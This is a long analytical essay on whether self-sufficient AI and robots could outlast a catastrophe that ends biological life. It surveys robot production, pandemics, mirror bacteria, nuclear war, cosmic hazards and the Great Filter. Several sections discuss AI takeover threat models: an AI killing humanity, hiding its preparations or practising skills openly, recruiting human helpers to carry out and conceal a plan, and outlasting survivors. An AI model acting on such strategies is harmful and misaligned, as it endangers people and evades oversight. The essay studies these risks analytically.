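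Cotra thinks a superintelligent system could direct people and robots in laboratory research that leads to tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Lee accepts that a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find a solution, but says it might take decades to develop. He compares the problem to flight. Aeroplanes outperform birds in some ways, but nobody knows how to build a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and can land on a branch. This disagreement is hard to settle with evidence from robotics because it depends on how quickly an AI much cleverer than us could invent new technology.

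*The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) gives a slower forecast than Cotra's, based on a less convincing method. Yamakawa listed 21 technologies that AI would need to sustain itself, asked chatbots of 2023 to rate the difficulty of each, and concluded that full independence would probably take more than a century. But the chatbots disagreed, and one run reversed the usual pattern by rating the technologies as easiest to achieve in space without human help. The list also includes following human ethics, which the chatbots rated as extremely difficult without people, though machines wouldn't need it just to keep a power station running. Yamakawa warns against relying heavily on the predictions, and they add little to either side of the debate.

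### Robots in late 2026

The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that 5 million industrial robots were in operation in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China, and the federation forecasts 806,000 installations in 2029. MERICS, a research institute that studies China, notes that most industrial robots in Chinese factories are fixed, single-purpose machines. A robot that can weld car doors for years still can't travel to a power station and repair it.

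Humanoid robots are far less common, but their numbers are growing much faster. Installations reached 16,000 in 2025, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*. Counterpoint's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports that manufacturers shipped over 22,000 in the first half of 2026, almost four times as many as in the same months of 2025. *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026), from the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, puts shipments for the first nine months of 2026 above 38,000.

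Most of these machines do nothing that would help keep an AI running. Manufacturing accounted for 13% of the first-half total and logistics for 5%, together about 4,000 robots. IDC (2026), another market research firm, found that more than 85% of humanoid deployments were in performances, education, data collection and guided tours. The humanoids working in Chinese factories are "only half as efficient as humans", according to an assessment that MERICS quotes.

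Robots' abilities are improving quickly. In November, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model for controlling robots. The Chinese news site Ifeng's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, where a humanoid picked metal brackets out of bins and placed them in the right order with a 96% success rate. Google did not disclose the number of attempts. Another Ifeng report, *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), gives results from separate dexterity tests. The new model had a success rate of 93% at closing a toolbox and 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan with a brush, while an earlier model scored 0 on both.

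This supports Cotra's view that better software can get much more out of existing kinds of robot. It also shows how much robots still need to improve. If a repair took twenty steps and a robot managed each one 96% of the time, it would complete the repair without a mistake only 44% of the time. A person nearby can correct the mistakes in the other 56% of repairs. Without people, that robot or another one would have to notice and correct them.

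The same growth in production could support either forecast in the dispute about scaling, depending on how long the robots last. Counterpoint expects humanoid shipments to exceed 50,000 in 2026. If production doubled every year from there, manufacturers would have built about 100 million humanoids by the end of 2036, which is the low end of Lee's range and close to Cotra's date. But that total includes robots that would no longer work. If each lasted a year, about 50 million would be working in 2036. If each lasted only a week, like the one with the faulty elbow, about a million would be.

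Production might not double every year, either. IDC forecasts shipments of just over 510,000 in 2030, whereas yearly doubling would give 800,000. But according to Luisa Rodriguez's summary of his view, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thinks superintelligent systems could create a robot economy in months, partly by converting car factories. On durability, AgiBot, which had built 20,000 humanoids by September, told Global Times that making a prototype, mass-producing it and maintaining it for years were entirely separate challenges (*Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026).

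### An AI that killed everyone today

AI Impacts argues that an AI that killed everyone in a society like ours would probably destroy itself, because it would have killed the people who run its power stations and make its chips. AI Impacts uses this argument to question a well-known picture of AI takeover. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, had described losing a conflict with a powerful AI as at least as deadly as everyone on Earth suddenly falling over dead.

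AI Impacts considers four objections.

The AI might be able to work out how to do all those jobs, but unless it had practised them, its future would depend on untested skills. Robot hands as good as human ones wouldn't guarantee success, since people still need years to learn a trade.

An AI could first practise operating without people. AI Impacts accepts this but thinks people would notice. It is much harder for an AI to hide a chip factory than to hide its intentions.

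It could force or persuade the necessary workers to help until it no longer needed them. But it would need people in many firms and countries to cooperate, which is harder to get than cooperation from a small group it had chosen.

Finally, the AI might not care whether it survived. The usual argument that AI would kill everyone depends on it having long-term goals, which would also give it a reason to survive so that it could pursue them. An AI without such goals would have less reason to seize power. AI Impacts admits that this does not rule out something like a murder-suicide.

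One commenter on the post accepted that an AI would need people for at least some time, but thought the interesting question was how long. The commenter complained that the post exaggerates the difficulties because it never tries to solve them from the AI's point of view. The post leaves out, for example, the stock of existing chips. An AI with millions of spare processors might have decades to learn how to make new ones, provided it could keep the power on.

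The reply about secrecy also looks weaker now. Companies are openly trying to automate factories and chip production for profit, so an AI could practise many of the skills it would need without hiding anything.

Machines' dependence on people offers reassurance about AI only until machines can sustain themselves, and only if the AI plans ahead and understands its own weaknesses. It is a stronger objection to the idea that machines could be a backup for biological life. A cautious AI might wait until it was self-sufficient before killing anyone, but an asteroid or a natural pandemic could come before machines reached that point.

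### AI that needs a few human helpers

Full self-sufficiency is a demanding standard, and AI may come close to it long before meeting it. Cotra describes a population of AIs that relies on a thousand people wearing head cameras and earpieces. The AIs have all the expert knowledge and direct the people's manual work. *The industrial explosion*, an essay on how AI could transform physical production, treats AI-directed human labour as the first stage and fully autonomous robot factories as the second.

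Lee agrees that AI could run a society in this way at least a decade before robots could do everything, though he hopes people would refuse. But he thinks it would take tens of millions of human workers, because somebody has to be at the mine in Chile when the machinery jams and somebody else has to crawl under a building to connect a cable. Cotra thinks millions of robots might need only thousands of humans. She guesses that AI now depends on tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees.

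The difference matters a great deal for disasters that leave some survivors. A plague that spared one person in a million would leave about 8,000 people. They might be enough for Cotra's version of the arrangement, if they could reach the right places and were willing to help, but they would be far too few for Lee's.

The number of people an AI needs matters much less for the argument for hurrying. Premise 1 describes the end of all biological sentience, which includes the helpers. An AI that needs a thousand people would then fail as surely as one that needs ten million, although it might take longer. If the helpers survive, biological sentience hasn't ended, so the machines are not yet its successors. The one exception is that a group in a sealed shelter might live long enough to build the last few robots the AI needed, and then die out.

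### Machines that survive switched off

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, so it could outlast humanity in storage. If the power failed, copies would remain on drives all over the world. Unpowered flash memory can lose its data within years, but manufacturers rate some archival tape for about thirty years, and engraved glass might last for thousands.

But someone or something has to turn it back on. Another intelligent species might evolve and find the file, although this is very unlikely if only microbes survive. Visitors from another planet might find it, as Lavazza and Vilaça imagine them finding human knowledge. A computer with its own solar panels could restart itself after each night, but it would not be dormant, and its parts would wear out.

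A dormant model presumably feels nothing, even if it would be sentient when running. It preserves only the possibility of future experience, and the value of that possibility depends on the chance of a restart. If that chance were one in a thousand, the file would preserve only a thousandth of the value of a machine civilisation that was certain to continue. Storing models is so cheap that it might still be worth doing, but that doesn't mean machines already provide a backup.

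### A test for any proposed backup

We can test whether machines could serve as a backup for biological life by asking how long they would last if nobody came to work and nothing else went wrong.

An ordinary data centre would probably stop within days without people. One with solar power, repair robots and a warehouse of spare chips might run for decades. Only a system that could make its own chips, robots and power equipment would keep going after the spares ran out. A system should be judged on what it already does, because a company's plan to automate its factories later would not help if people died first.

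If the machines cannot carry on without people, the loss of people is a common-cause failure, because it ends human life and also removes the labour that the machines depend on. Until the machines are self-sufficient, they may be more fragile than the humanity they are meant to back up. A catastrophe that killed 99% of people would leave 80 million survivors, who could live without chip factories, whereas advanced AI could not last indefinitely without them.

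Passing the test is necessary for survival but doesn't guarantee it, since a catastrophe might also destroy the mines, factories and power stations. The chance that machines outlast a catastrophe is the chance that they are self-sufficient when it happens, multiplied by the chance that enough of their industry then survives. If a catastrophe had a 50% chance of sparing enough industry, the machines' chance of outlasting it would be practically zero if it happened this year. On Cotra's forecast, their chance would be more than 25% in 2036. On Lee's, it would still be below 5% in 2046.

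## Going through the catastrophes one by one

The 50% in that example was only an illustration. No single figure could cover every catastrophe, because a virus would leave every chip factory standing, while a big enough asteroid would destroy them all. For each catastrophe we need to know what happens to people, to other sentient animals and to machines.

Machines' survival also depends on whether they still need people and whether any of them are elsewhere in the solar system. A self-sufficient machine colony in space could survive the loss of all industry on Earth, whereas a satellite that relies on spare parts from Earth would last only as long as the parts it already had.

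### Pandemics

In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published a study of whether AI could wipe out humanity. Its first author, Michael Vermeer, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team started from the hypothesis that people are too numerous, adaptable and spread out for AI to kill them all, then looked for a way AI could do it with nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change. They set aside the question of whether an AI would try. The study is also useful for assessing other disasters, because if a determined adversary would struggle to kill everyone with a given hazard, an accident is even less likely to.

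The team judged that pathogens could plausibly cause extinction. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. A combination of pathogens might kill nearly 100%, but some communities would isolate themselves. The AI would have to find another way to reach them, whereas nobody would be hunting for the survivors of a natural pandemic.

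Even a pandemic that killed every human would probably not satisfy premise 1, because a pathogen usually infects a limited range of species. The pandemic would not damage hardware, so self-sufficient machines would keep running alongside surviving animals such as elephants and crows.

### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right glove. Life on Earth almost always uses right-handed sugars in DNA and left-handed amino acids in proteins. Mirror bacteria would be artificial organisms with these molecules reversed. None exists yet, but *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) says scientists might be able to develop mirror life in the next 10 to 30 years.

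Immune systems detect bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, and the viruses and single-celled predators that keep bacteria in check also depend on molecular shape. Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, argue that mirror bacteria would escape most of these defences because their molecules would have the wrong shape. Mirror bacteria would probably grow slowly, since much of the food around them would also be the wrong shape, but they could live on nutrients that have no handedness, and even slow-growing bacteria can become very common if almost nothing kills them.

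The same could happen inside a human body. As a rough guide to how bad an infection might be, Cooper and Sweere describe two inherited disorders that each disable part of the immune system. Both kill at least 40% of patients despite aggressive treatment, and mirror bacteria would probably evade more of the immune system than either disorder disables.

Animals and plants recognise microbes in similar ways, so mirror bacteria could do far more damage than an ordinary plague. Doctors might be able to treat some human patients, but nobody could treat all the living things in an ocean. In a 2024 warning quoted by The Independent, a group of scientists could not rule out "pervasive lethal infections" in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species. An essay on The Roots of Progress suggests that in a world overrun by mirror bacteria, the best outcome might be that humans survive along with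 a few species we need and can protect.

Nobody has made a mirror organism, so all this is prediction. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety examined the 2024 analysis and supported its key findings. But *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the National Academies' record of a workshop, includes one speaker's view that significant evidence about the threat is lacking and that experts disagree about how mirror cells would fare in nature. Sweere works for the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that was set up to support discussion of these risks and that requested the workshop.

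If the severe view is right, mirror bacteria come closer than any other hazard to the catastrophe in the argument for hurrying. They could kill sentient animals on land and in the sea without damaging electrical equipment. But the severe view concerns a substantial fraction of species, not all of them. Biologists have named roughly 70,000 vertebrate species. If only 1% could live alongside mirror bacteria, 700 would remain and biological sentience would continue.

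### Nuclear war

Vermeer's team concluded that nuclear war would probably not kill everyone, even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads. There are too few warheads to target everyone directly or to irradiate all usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs.

The death toll could still be enormous, mainly because smoke from burning cities might block sunlight and ruin harvests for years. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, cites one estimate that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people. It also cites another team that expects much less soot and a milder outcome.

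Researchers broadly agree that a large amount of soot high in the atmosphere would cool the whole planet, but they disagree about whether burning cities would send enough of it above the weather, where rain cannot quickly wash it out. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that scientists at universities and civilian agencies tend to predict severe cooling, while those at American nuclear weapons laboratories tend to doubt it. He suspects that institutional interests have shaped the debate. A United Nations panel expects to publish a study in 2027.

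Other animals would suffer too, but many species would survive. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) reports that in the worst cases, the light available for photosynthesis in the sea could fall by up to 50%. Ozone loss would let in more ultraviolet light, but cooler water would mix more, temporarily raising nutrient levels at the surface by about 30%. The committee proposed scenarios with up to 2,000 warheads for future research, but did no modelling and left out radioactive fallout. It stressed that uncertainty builds up at every step from the explosions to the ecosystems.

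*Extinction magnitude of animals in the near future* estimates that 12–14% of animal species will most likely be lost without a major nuclear war and 28–31% with one. Its worst case with a war is 43–51%. That would be a mass extinction, but about half of all animal species would survive.

Advanced machines might fare worse in a war than people or other animals. An enemy has reasons to attack the power stations, ports and factories that machines depend on, but no reason to attack wild animals. A small number of factories also make the most advanced chips, so a war that left three billion people alive could still end production of those chips.

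Self-sufficient machines would be in a similar position unless they had spread their factories widely. They would also need a source of power other than sunlight. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios*, which plans diets for a world with 150 million tonnes of soot in the upper atmosphere, lists the damage to industry and energy among its significant uncertainties. A self-sufficient colony on the Moon would escape the soot, though it might also be a target.

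### Asteroids and supervolcanoes

A large asteroid impact or volcanic eruption could also block sunlight and cause mass starvation. *Preliminary Automated Determination of Edibility of Alternative Foods*, a study of emergency food, treats nuclear war as the most probable cause of blocked sunlight. It cites two models that put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at about 1% a year. If that rate stayed the same, the chance over a century would be 63%.

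Natural disasters on this scale are much rarer. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* counts 18 mass extinctions in the past 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years. Animals survived all of them. According to *The Resilience of Life to Astrophysical Events* (Sloan, Alves Batista and Loeb, 2017), the asteroid that probably killed the dinosaurs wiped out about 75% of species, including nearly all land animals heavier than 25 kilograms, but around 90% of bony fish species survived and deep-sea creatures were largely unaffected. Humans weigh more than 25 kilograms, but unlike dinosaurs they can store food and build shelters.

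Sloan and colleagues asked what it would take to kill all life on Earth. They based their answer on the tardigrade, a tiny animal that can survive a few minutes at 150°C and about a thousand times the radiation that would kill a person. They reasoned that an event would have to boil the oceans to kill every tardigrade in the sea.

Heating the oceans by 1°C takes 5.6 × 10²⁴ joules, so heating them by 100°C takes a hundred times as much. An asteroid would need a mass of at least 1.7 × 10¹⁸ kilograms to deliver that energy. Only 19 known asteroids and a few dwarf planets are heavy enough. Sloan and colleagues estimate the rate of such impacts at no more than about 1 in 100,000 per billion years. Their figure for all the astrophysical events they studied is less than 1 in 10 million per billion years, which is hard to reconcile with the higher limit for asteroids alone. The higher figure is the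 more cautious one to use.

But premise 1 concerns sentience, and fish would die long before tardigrades did. Suppose that warming the whole ocean by 20°C would kill every fish, octopus and whale. That takes a fifth of the energy, so the asteroid would need a mass of about 3.4 × 10¹⁷ kilograms. A rock 10 kilometres across, about the size of the one that killed the dinosaurs, has a mass of roughly 10¹⁵ kilograms, so the asteroid would have to be a few hundred times more massive. Any impact big enough to kill all the fish would also scorch the land, where the machines are, and almost certainly destroy the factories.

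Some self-sufficient machines might survive a smaller impact, like the one that killed the dinosaurs, if they had nuclear or geothermal power and factories on several continents. A supervolcano would do less damage to distant buildings, although wet ash conducts electricity and can short-circuit power lines over a wide area. Self-sufficient machines elsewhere in the solar system would survive any of these events, including one that boiled the oceans.

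### Electromagnetic pulses and solar storms

Some events do most of their damage to electrical equipment. A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the Earth can produce an electromagnetic pulse without killing anyone directly. According to Power Magazine's *EMP Threat Real but Limited, EPRI Says in Much-Anticipated Report*, the first part of the pulse rises within billionths of a second and can reach 50,000 volts per metre on the ground, enough to damage electronics. A slower part lasts from a second to several minutes and drives currents through long power lines. These currents can overheat transformers and make the grid's voltage collapse.

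A burst at a height of 200 kilometres could affect about 3 million square miles, close to the area of the contiguous United States, although the field would be weaker away from the centre. In 1962 an American test 900 miles from Hawaii knocked out 36 strings of streetlights.

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), whose supporters include electricity companies, spent three years studying the threat of an electromagnetic pulse to the American grid. It concluded in 2019 that a pulse could black out a region but not the whole country, and would damage few large transformers. Recovery would take about as long as after other large blackouts, provided utilities had protected their equipment against the fast part of the pulse. EPRI was less certain how damaged relays and generator controls would affect the grid over a longer period.

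Members of a defence task force dispute these conclusions. In OTH Journal's *Electromagnetic Pulse Threats to America's Electric Grid* (2019), they praised EPRI's tests of relays but argued that policymakers who relied on its report would leave the grid without effective protection. EPRI's study also covered only the transmission system, while Randy Horton, an EPRI expert, warns in EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them* that a real pulse "would hit everything".

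A solar storm can have a similar effect. When a large burst of charged gas from the Sun hits the Earth's magnetic field, it causes a geomagnetic disturbance, which EPRI (2017) compares to the slow part of a nuclear pulse. In March 1989 one of these storms blacked out Quebec for about nine hours. Solar storms have no equivalent of the fast part of the pulse, so most small electronics on the ground would be safe. The atmosphere also protects people and other animals from the radiation.

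Unlike a pandemic, a severe solar storm directly harms machines rather than living things. People would suffer without electricity, and some would die, but humanity lived without it for most of its history. Advanced AI cannot run without electricity, and today it would depend on human engineers to repair the grid and switch the machines back on.

Self-sufficient machines would have to repair the damage from a solar storm themselves. They could reduce the danger by running many sites on local power, since the storm induces large currents only in long lines. Machines in space would need more shielding from radiation than machines on the ground.

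### Damage that nobody can repair

Whether machines would survive a disaster depends partly on whether anything could repair the damage, which people often overlook when they estimate how much hardware would be destroyed. An electromagnetic pulse might leave 99% of the world's processors working but ruin a transformer that supplies a chip factory. Large transformers are often made to order, and utilities can wait years for a new one. If the transformer factory had also lost power, the machines would have no way to replace the ruined one.

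Suppose a self-sufficient economy needs 200 kinds of factory and has one of each. If each factory independently has a 99% chance of surviving a disaster, the economy will lose only two on average, but the chance of keeping all 200 is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Unless the machines can rebuild or do without what they have lost, they will eventually run out of something they need.

A second copy of each factory would greatly raise the chance of keeping at least one of every kind, to about 98% if the copies survived or failed independently. In practice they might not, because one storm or war could destroy both.

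People can also make the opposite mistake and take a temporary shutdown for permanent destruction. If a power grid shuts down across a continent but its safety equipment has worked properly, engineers might restart it within days. Recovery depends on whether the survivors, human or artificial, still have the parts, power and skills to rebuild.

### Supernovae and gamma-ray bursts

Sloan and colleagues calculate that an exploding star would have to be within 0.04 parsecs, or about an eighth of a light year, to boil the oceans. The nearest star to the Sun is more than thirty times as far away and is too small to explode as a supernova. Even a supernova at that distance would warm the oceans by only about 0.1°C. The nearest star that might become a supernova is about 45 parsecs away.

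A gamma-ray burst concentrates its energy into narrow beams, so it could boil the oceans from up to 13.8 parsecs away if a beam hit the Earth. Sloan and colleagues estimate the chance of that at about 3 in 10 billion per billion years.

Weaker bursts are much more common. *Gamma Ray Bursts Effects on Extinction and Survivability in the Galaxy* (Sade, Tsarfati and Birnholtz, 2026) cites an estimate that the Earth has about a 50% chance, over 500 million years, of being hit by a burst that would destroy more than 90% of its ozone. At a constant rate, that is about 1 in 7 million per century. After such a burst, harmful ultraviolet light would reach the surface for up to a decade.

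Such a burst could cause one of the worst mass extinctions in the history of complex life, but it would not kill all sentient animals. The burst would be so brief that its gamma rays would hit only about half of the planet. Water and soil would protect many animals from both the gamma rays and the ultraviolet light, and nocturnal animals would avoid most of the ultraviolet. Sade and colleagues argue that our ancestors were well protected for most of the past 540 million years, first by living in the sea and later by being active at night.

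Most machines on the ground would also survive the radiation, although ultraviolet light would gradually damage exposed plastics. Many people could stay indoors, but their crops would still be exposed, and the resulting crop losses might leave today's machines without many of the workers they need.

Machines in space would be in more danger than machines on Earth because they would have no atmosphere to shield them. A burst that destroyed most of the ozone would deliver about 100 kilojoules per square metre. A rough calculation gives a dose of 300 grays to unshielded silicon, which could ruin many ordinary chips. A colony could protect its computers and spare parts by putting them under a few metres of rock.

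### Decay of the vacuum

Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) explains that if it isn't, it could fall to a lower one, either spontaneously or after a violent enough disturbance. *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) describes how the change would spread outwards at the speed of light, possibly destroying the universe as we know it. Nobody could see it coming, because light from the event would arrive no sooner than the destruction.

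Neither self-sufficiency nor a colony on Mars would protect machines, since light travels from Earth to Mars in minutes. Machines would be safe only if they were so far away that the expansion of the universe kept the destruction from ever reaching them.

Tegmark and Bostrom point out that the Earth's survival for about 4.5 billion years doesn't show that vacuum decay is extremely rare, because nobody could find themselves in a part of the universe that had already been destroyed. Even if most regions lasted only 10,000 years, any observers would be in one of the few that had lasted much longer.

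Tegmark and Bostrom use the Earth's formation date to get around this problem. The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, when many other habitable planets were already much older. If vacuum decay were common, few regions of space would last long enough to contain a planet that formed so late, and most observers would live on planets that formed earlier. They calculate that the average time between such events is more than 2.5 billion years with 95% confidence, and more than 1.1 billion with 99.9%. The chance of vacuum decay in any given century is therefore at most about 1 in 10 million.

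Kent objects in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* that this reasoning fails for most disasters. An asteroid cannot destroy a planet that hasn't formed yet, so planets that form late are no less likely to reach a given age than those that form early. We therefore cannot use the Earth's formation date to estimate how often asteroids destroy planets.

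Kent's objection is right about asteroids, but it does not show that vacuum decay could be frequent, because vacuum decay would destroy a region of space whether or not it contained any planets. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes and rely on the formation date only for vacuum decay. For other disasters they use different evidence, such as measured impact rates and the fact that no planet from Mercury to Neptune has turned into a black hole.

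The limit does not cover man-made disasters in general, such as nuclear war or engineered microbes. Tegmark and Bostrom extend it to particle accelerators, though, because cosmic rays cause similar collisions in nature. If natural collisions would trigger a disaster at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators, the risk from accelerators is at most 1 in a trillion a year. Kent replies that the most cautious assumptions support a factor of only ten, which would raise the accelerator limit a hundredfold.

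### An AI that kills people

Vermeer's team found that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction. It would need extinction as a goal, control of the physical systems that make the threat possible, and enough human helpers to carry out and hide the plan. It would also have to keep operating without people, because killing the last survivors would take further action after society had collapsed.

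In an online discussion of the Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, one commenter replied that an AI already in control of the world would not need to hurry. It could turn people against each other or take as long as it liked to plan. This is a reasonable objection to the RAND study, which emphasises how hard it would be to reach isolated survivors. Isolation offers much less protection if the AI has taken over permanently and can keep searching.

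The RAND study also considered climate change. Vermeer thinks ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. But industry can produce much more powerful greenhouse gases that last for hundreds or thousands of years, and a few hundred million tonnes of them could make the planet uninhabitable for humans.

Such heat would probably kill most large land animals too. The deep ocean would warm much more slowly, so some marine animals might survive for centuries after the last person died, or even until the planet cooled. Computer chips can run at temperatures that would kill a human, so self-sufficient machines might need only better cooling. So extreme greenhouse heating is another catastrophe that could do far more harm to life than to machines.

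If the AI that caused the catastrophe were self-sufficient, it could become an artificial successor itself. But a backup designed by people might still not survive. As Erler argued, a hostile superintelligence might block other successors to use their resources. Distance would protect a colony less from an intelligent enemy than from an asteroid, because the enemy could send spacecraft or malicious software there.

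### The brightening Sun

The Sun grows about 1% brighter every 100 million years. Unless somebody intervenes, this will make the Earth too hot for complex life, probably in half a billion to two billion years. Sloan and colleagues note that a planet's star will eventually sterilize it even if no other disaster does.

Machines could probably stay on Earth longer than animals, since they tolerate more heat and don't need crops, but eventually they would have to leave too. Humans, or whatever they had evolved into, would have the same hundreds of millions of years to move elsewhere or shade the planet, so the machines would be useful as a backup only if nobody did either.

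### How few catastrophes suit a backup

In theory, many more events could kill every human than could kill every sentient animal. Humans are a single species of large land animal, and most depend on farming. An event that killed all sentient animals would also have to reach fish in the deep sea, animals in burrows and species that no human disease can infect. Physical disasters powerful enough to do that, such as an impact that heated the oceans, would usually destroy industry on Earth first.

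The main exceptions are mirror bacteria, extreme greenhouse heating and the brightening Sun. Mirror bacteria do not exist, and nobody has shown that they or extreme greenhouse heating would kill every sentient animal. People would have a very long time to prepare for the brightening Sun. A backup on Earth would therefore be useful mainly against disasters that people or AI might create in future.

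The case for a backup is stronger if the aim is to save civilisation, because human extinction alone would end it. For example, self-sufficient machines on Earth could help after a pandemic that killed all humans but left most other animals alive. Machines elsewhere in the solar system would help in many more cases, but so would a self-sustaining human settlement. Machines have the advantage of needing no air or food.

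In the table, "off Earth" means a self-sufficient colony elsewhere in the solar system. The entries for machines are judgements based on the evidence above.

| Catastrophe | People | Other sentient animals | Machines today | Self-sufficient machines on Earth | Self-sufficient machines off Earth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | Some probably survive, though engineered pathogens might kill everyone | Most survive | Fail if too few workers remain | Survive | Survive |
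| Mirror bacteria | Most or all might die | Many species might die out | Fail if too few workers remain | Survive | Survive |
| Nuclear war | Billions might die, but some probably survive | Many species survive | Could lose the chip industry | Depends on how widely factories are spread | Survive unless attacked |
| Supervolcano, or an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs | Many die, but some might survive | Many species survive, especially in the sea | Probably fail | Uncertain | Survive |
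| Impact that heats the whole ocean | All die | All or nearly all die | Destroyed | Destroyed | Survive |
| Gamma-ray burst that destroys most ozone | Many might die | Many survive in water, underground or at night | Depends on how many workers remain | Probably survive | Survive if well shielded |
| Severe solar storm | Nearly all survive | Survive | Damaged, but people can repair them | Survive if they can repair the grid | Survive if well shielded |
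| Vacuum decay | All die | All die | Destroyed | Destroyed | Destroyed |
| Hostile AI | All might die | Depends on what the AI does | Fail if too few workers remain | The hostile AI survives, but might destroy others | Might be attacked |
| Extreme greenhouse heating | All might die | Most large land animals die, but some sea animals might survive | Fail if too few workers remain | Probably survive | Survive |
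| Brightening Sun | All die unless they leave or shade the Earth | All die unless someone moves or protects them | Would wear out long before | Last longer than animals, but eventually fail | Survive for much longer |

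## What the silent sky implies about machine successors

Self-sufficient machines would survive several of the catastrophes that might kill everyone on Earth, and the same should be true on other planets. Wherever a civilisation built such machines and then died out, the machines should have carried on, and over billions of years some should have spread to other stars. Nobody has seen any sign of them. This gives us a way to check premise 2 without relying on forecasts about robots or viruses.

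### Hanson's argument

Hanson's *The Great Filter – Are We Almost Past It?* (1998) starts from the observation that life on Earth has spread into nearly every place where it could survive. A few individuals can settle a new place and their descendants fill it, even if the rest of the species stays where it was. Hanson expects the same of any civilisation that can travel between stars. Most of its members might prefer to stay at home in virtual worlds, but even they would want more matter and energy to run their computers. He thought self-copying intelligent machines weighing less than a kilogram might be able to make the journey within a few centuries.

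Such an expansion would be quick by cosmic standards and hard to miss. Hanson gives our own descendants a better than 1 in 1,000 chance of starting one within a million years. The colonists would probably turn asteroids into solar collectors and might enclose whole stars to capture their light. But astronomers can explain the stars and galaxies they see by ordinary physical processes that don't involve life. Hanson concludes that no civilisation has started to expand early enough and close enough for us to see the results.

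He then lists the stages between a lifeless planet and an expanding civilisation: a suitable star system, molecules that copy themselves, simple cells, complex cells, sex, bodies with many cells, animals that use tools, our present stage, and expansion. Scientists have a plausible account of how each stage could follow from the one before. Since nobody seems to have completed the series, at least one step must be much harder than it looks. If that step lies ahead of us, the filter is late, but it might stop us from spreading without killing us.

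We can't identify the hard steps by how long each one took. Hanson explains why with combination locks. Suppose you have one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and on average they would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. You will almost certainly fail, but in the rare cases where you succeed, the last two locks take the same time on average, about 0.24 hours each, although one is ten times harder than the other. Similarly, any planet with people on it must have got through its hard steps in time, however hard they were. The steady pace of evolution on Earth is therefore compatible with an early filter, and Hanson suspects that most of the filter came early.

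A late filter would have to be extraordinarily reliable. Hanson considers the possibility that only one in a million civilisations at our stage avoids nuclear war or ecological collapse. Even that would leave most of the filter unexplained, because six powers of ten are not enough to account for 10²² stars with no visible sign of life. He objects similarly to the suggestion that civilisations either destroy themselves or become too peaceful to colonise anything, since a few exceptions would be enough to fill the sky with colonies.

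Hanson's essay also says that an ecological collapse could act as a late filter only if it happened before a civilisation could do without its biology, for example by creating machine intelligence. Once the machines could look after themselves, the collapse would not stop them from expanding.

### An AI that spreads has passed the filter

In 2010 Katja Grace, who had just finished an undergraduate thesis on the Great Filter, applied similar reasoning to AI. If an AI kills its makers and then spreads through space, turning every star it reaches into something it values, a planet that began lifeless has still produced a visible civilisation, which is what the filter prevents. So AI killing its makers cannot explain why we see no other civilisations, unless something also stops the AI.

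In *Beware future filters*, a post from the same year on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson credited Grace with the point and ruled out any hostile AI that would leave a visible mark on the universe. For the same reason, he ruled out descendants whose values differ from ours and fast-spreading "grey goo", microscopic machines that copy themselves uncontrollably. His remaining candidates were slow grey goo, engineered pandemics, sudden extreme climate change, nuclear war, a totalitarian government that ends growth, and hostile aliens.

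Grace's point creates a conflict between two fears that often go together. According to the forum post *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* (UFAI stands for "unfriendly AI"), the more confident you are that the filter lies ahead, the less you should expect an expanding AI to kill us. Miller (2018), in *When two existential risks are better than one*, calls the two risks "anti-correlated". How far a person should shift from one fear to the other depends partly on how they reason from their own existence, which is a separate dispute.

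The same logic applies if the makers die for some other reason. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) notes that once a civilisation has self-replicating probes, a later filter no longer helps resolve the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens. The probes would keep spreading after their makers died.

A late filter could end civilisations before they have self-sufficient machines. Premise 2 might still be true in that case, because self-sufficient machines could have survived. The filter could also destroy the machines, which would support the common-cause reply. Or the machines might survive but never spread visibly, in which case many planets could have thriving machine populations that we know nothing about. The silence is evidence about whether machines spread, and so only indirect evidence about whether they survive.

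If a filter usually strikes before a civilisation's machine successors are ready, hurrying to build them may not help. Among a very large number of civilisations, some would have advanced unusually fast, on purpose or by luck. If speed had saved them, their machines ought to be visible by now. So a filter of this kind would have to strike long before anyone could build the machines, or strike sooner whenever technology advanced sooner.

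### Garrett's case that AI is the filter

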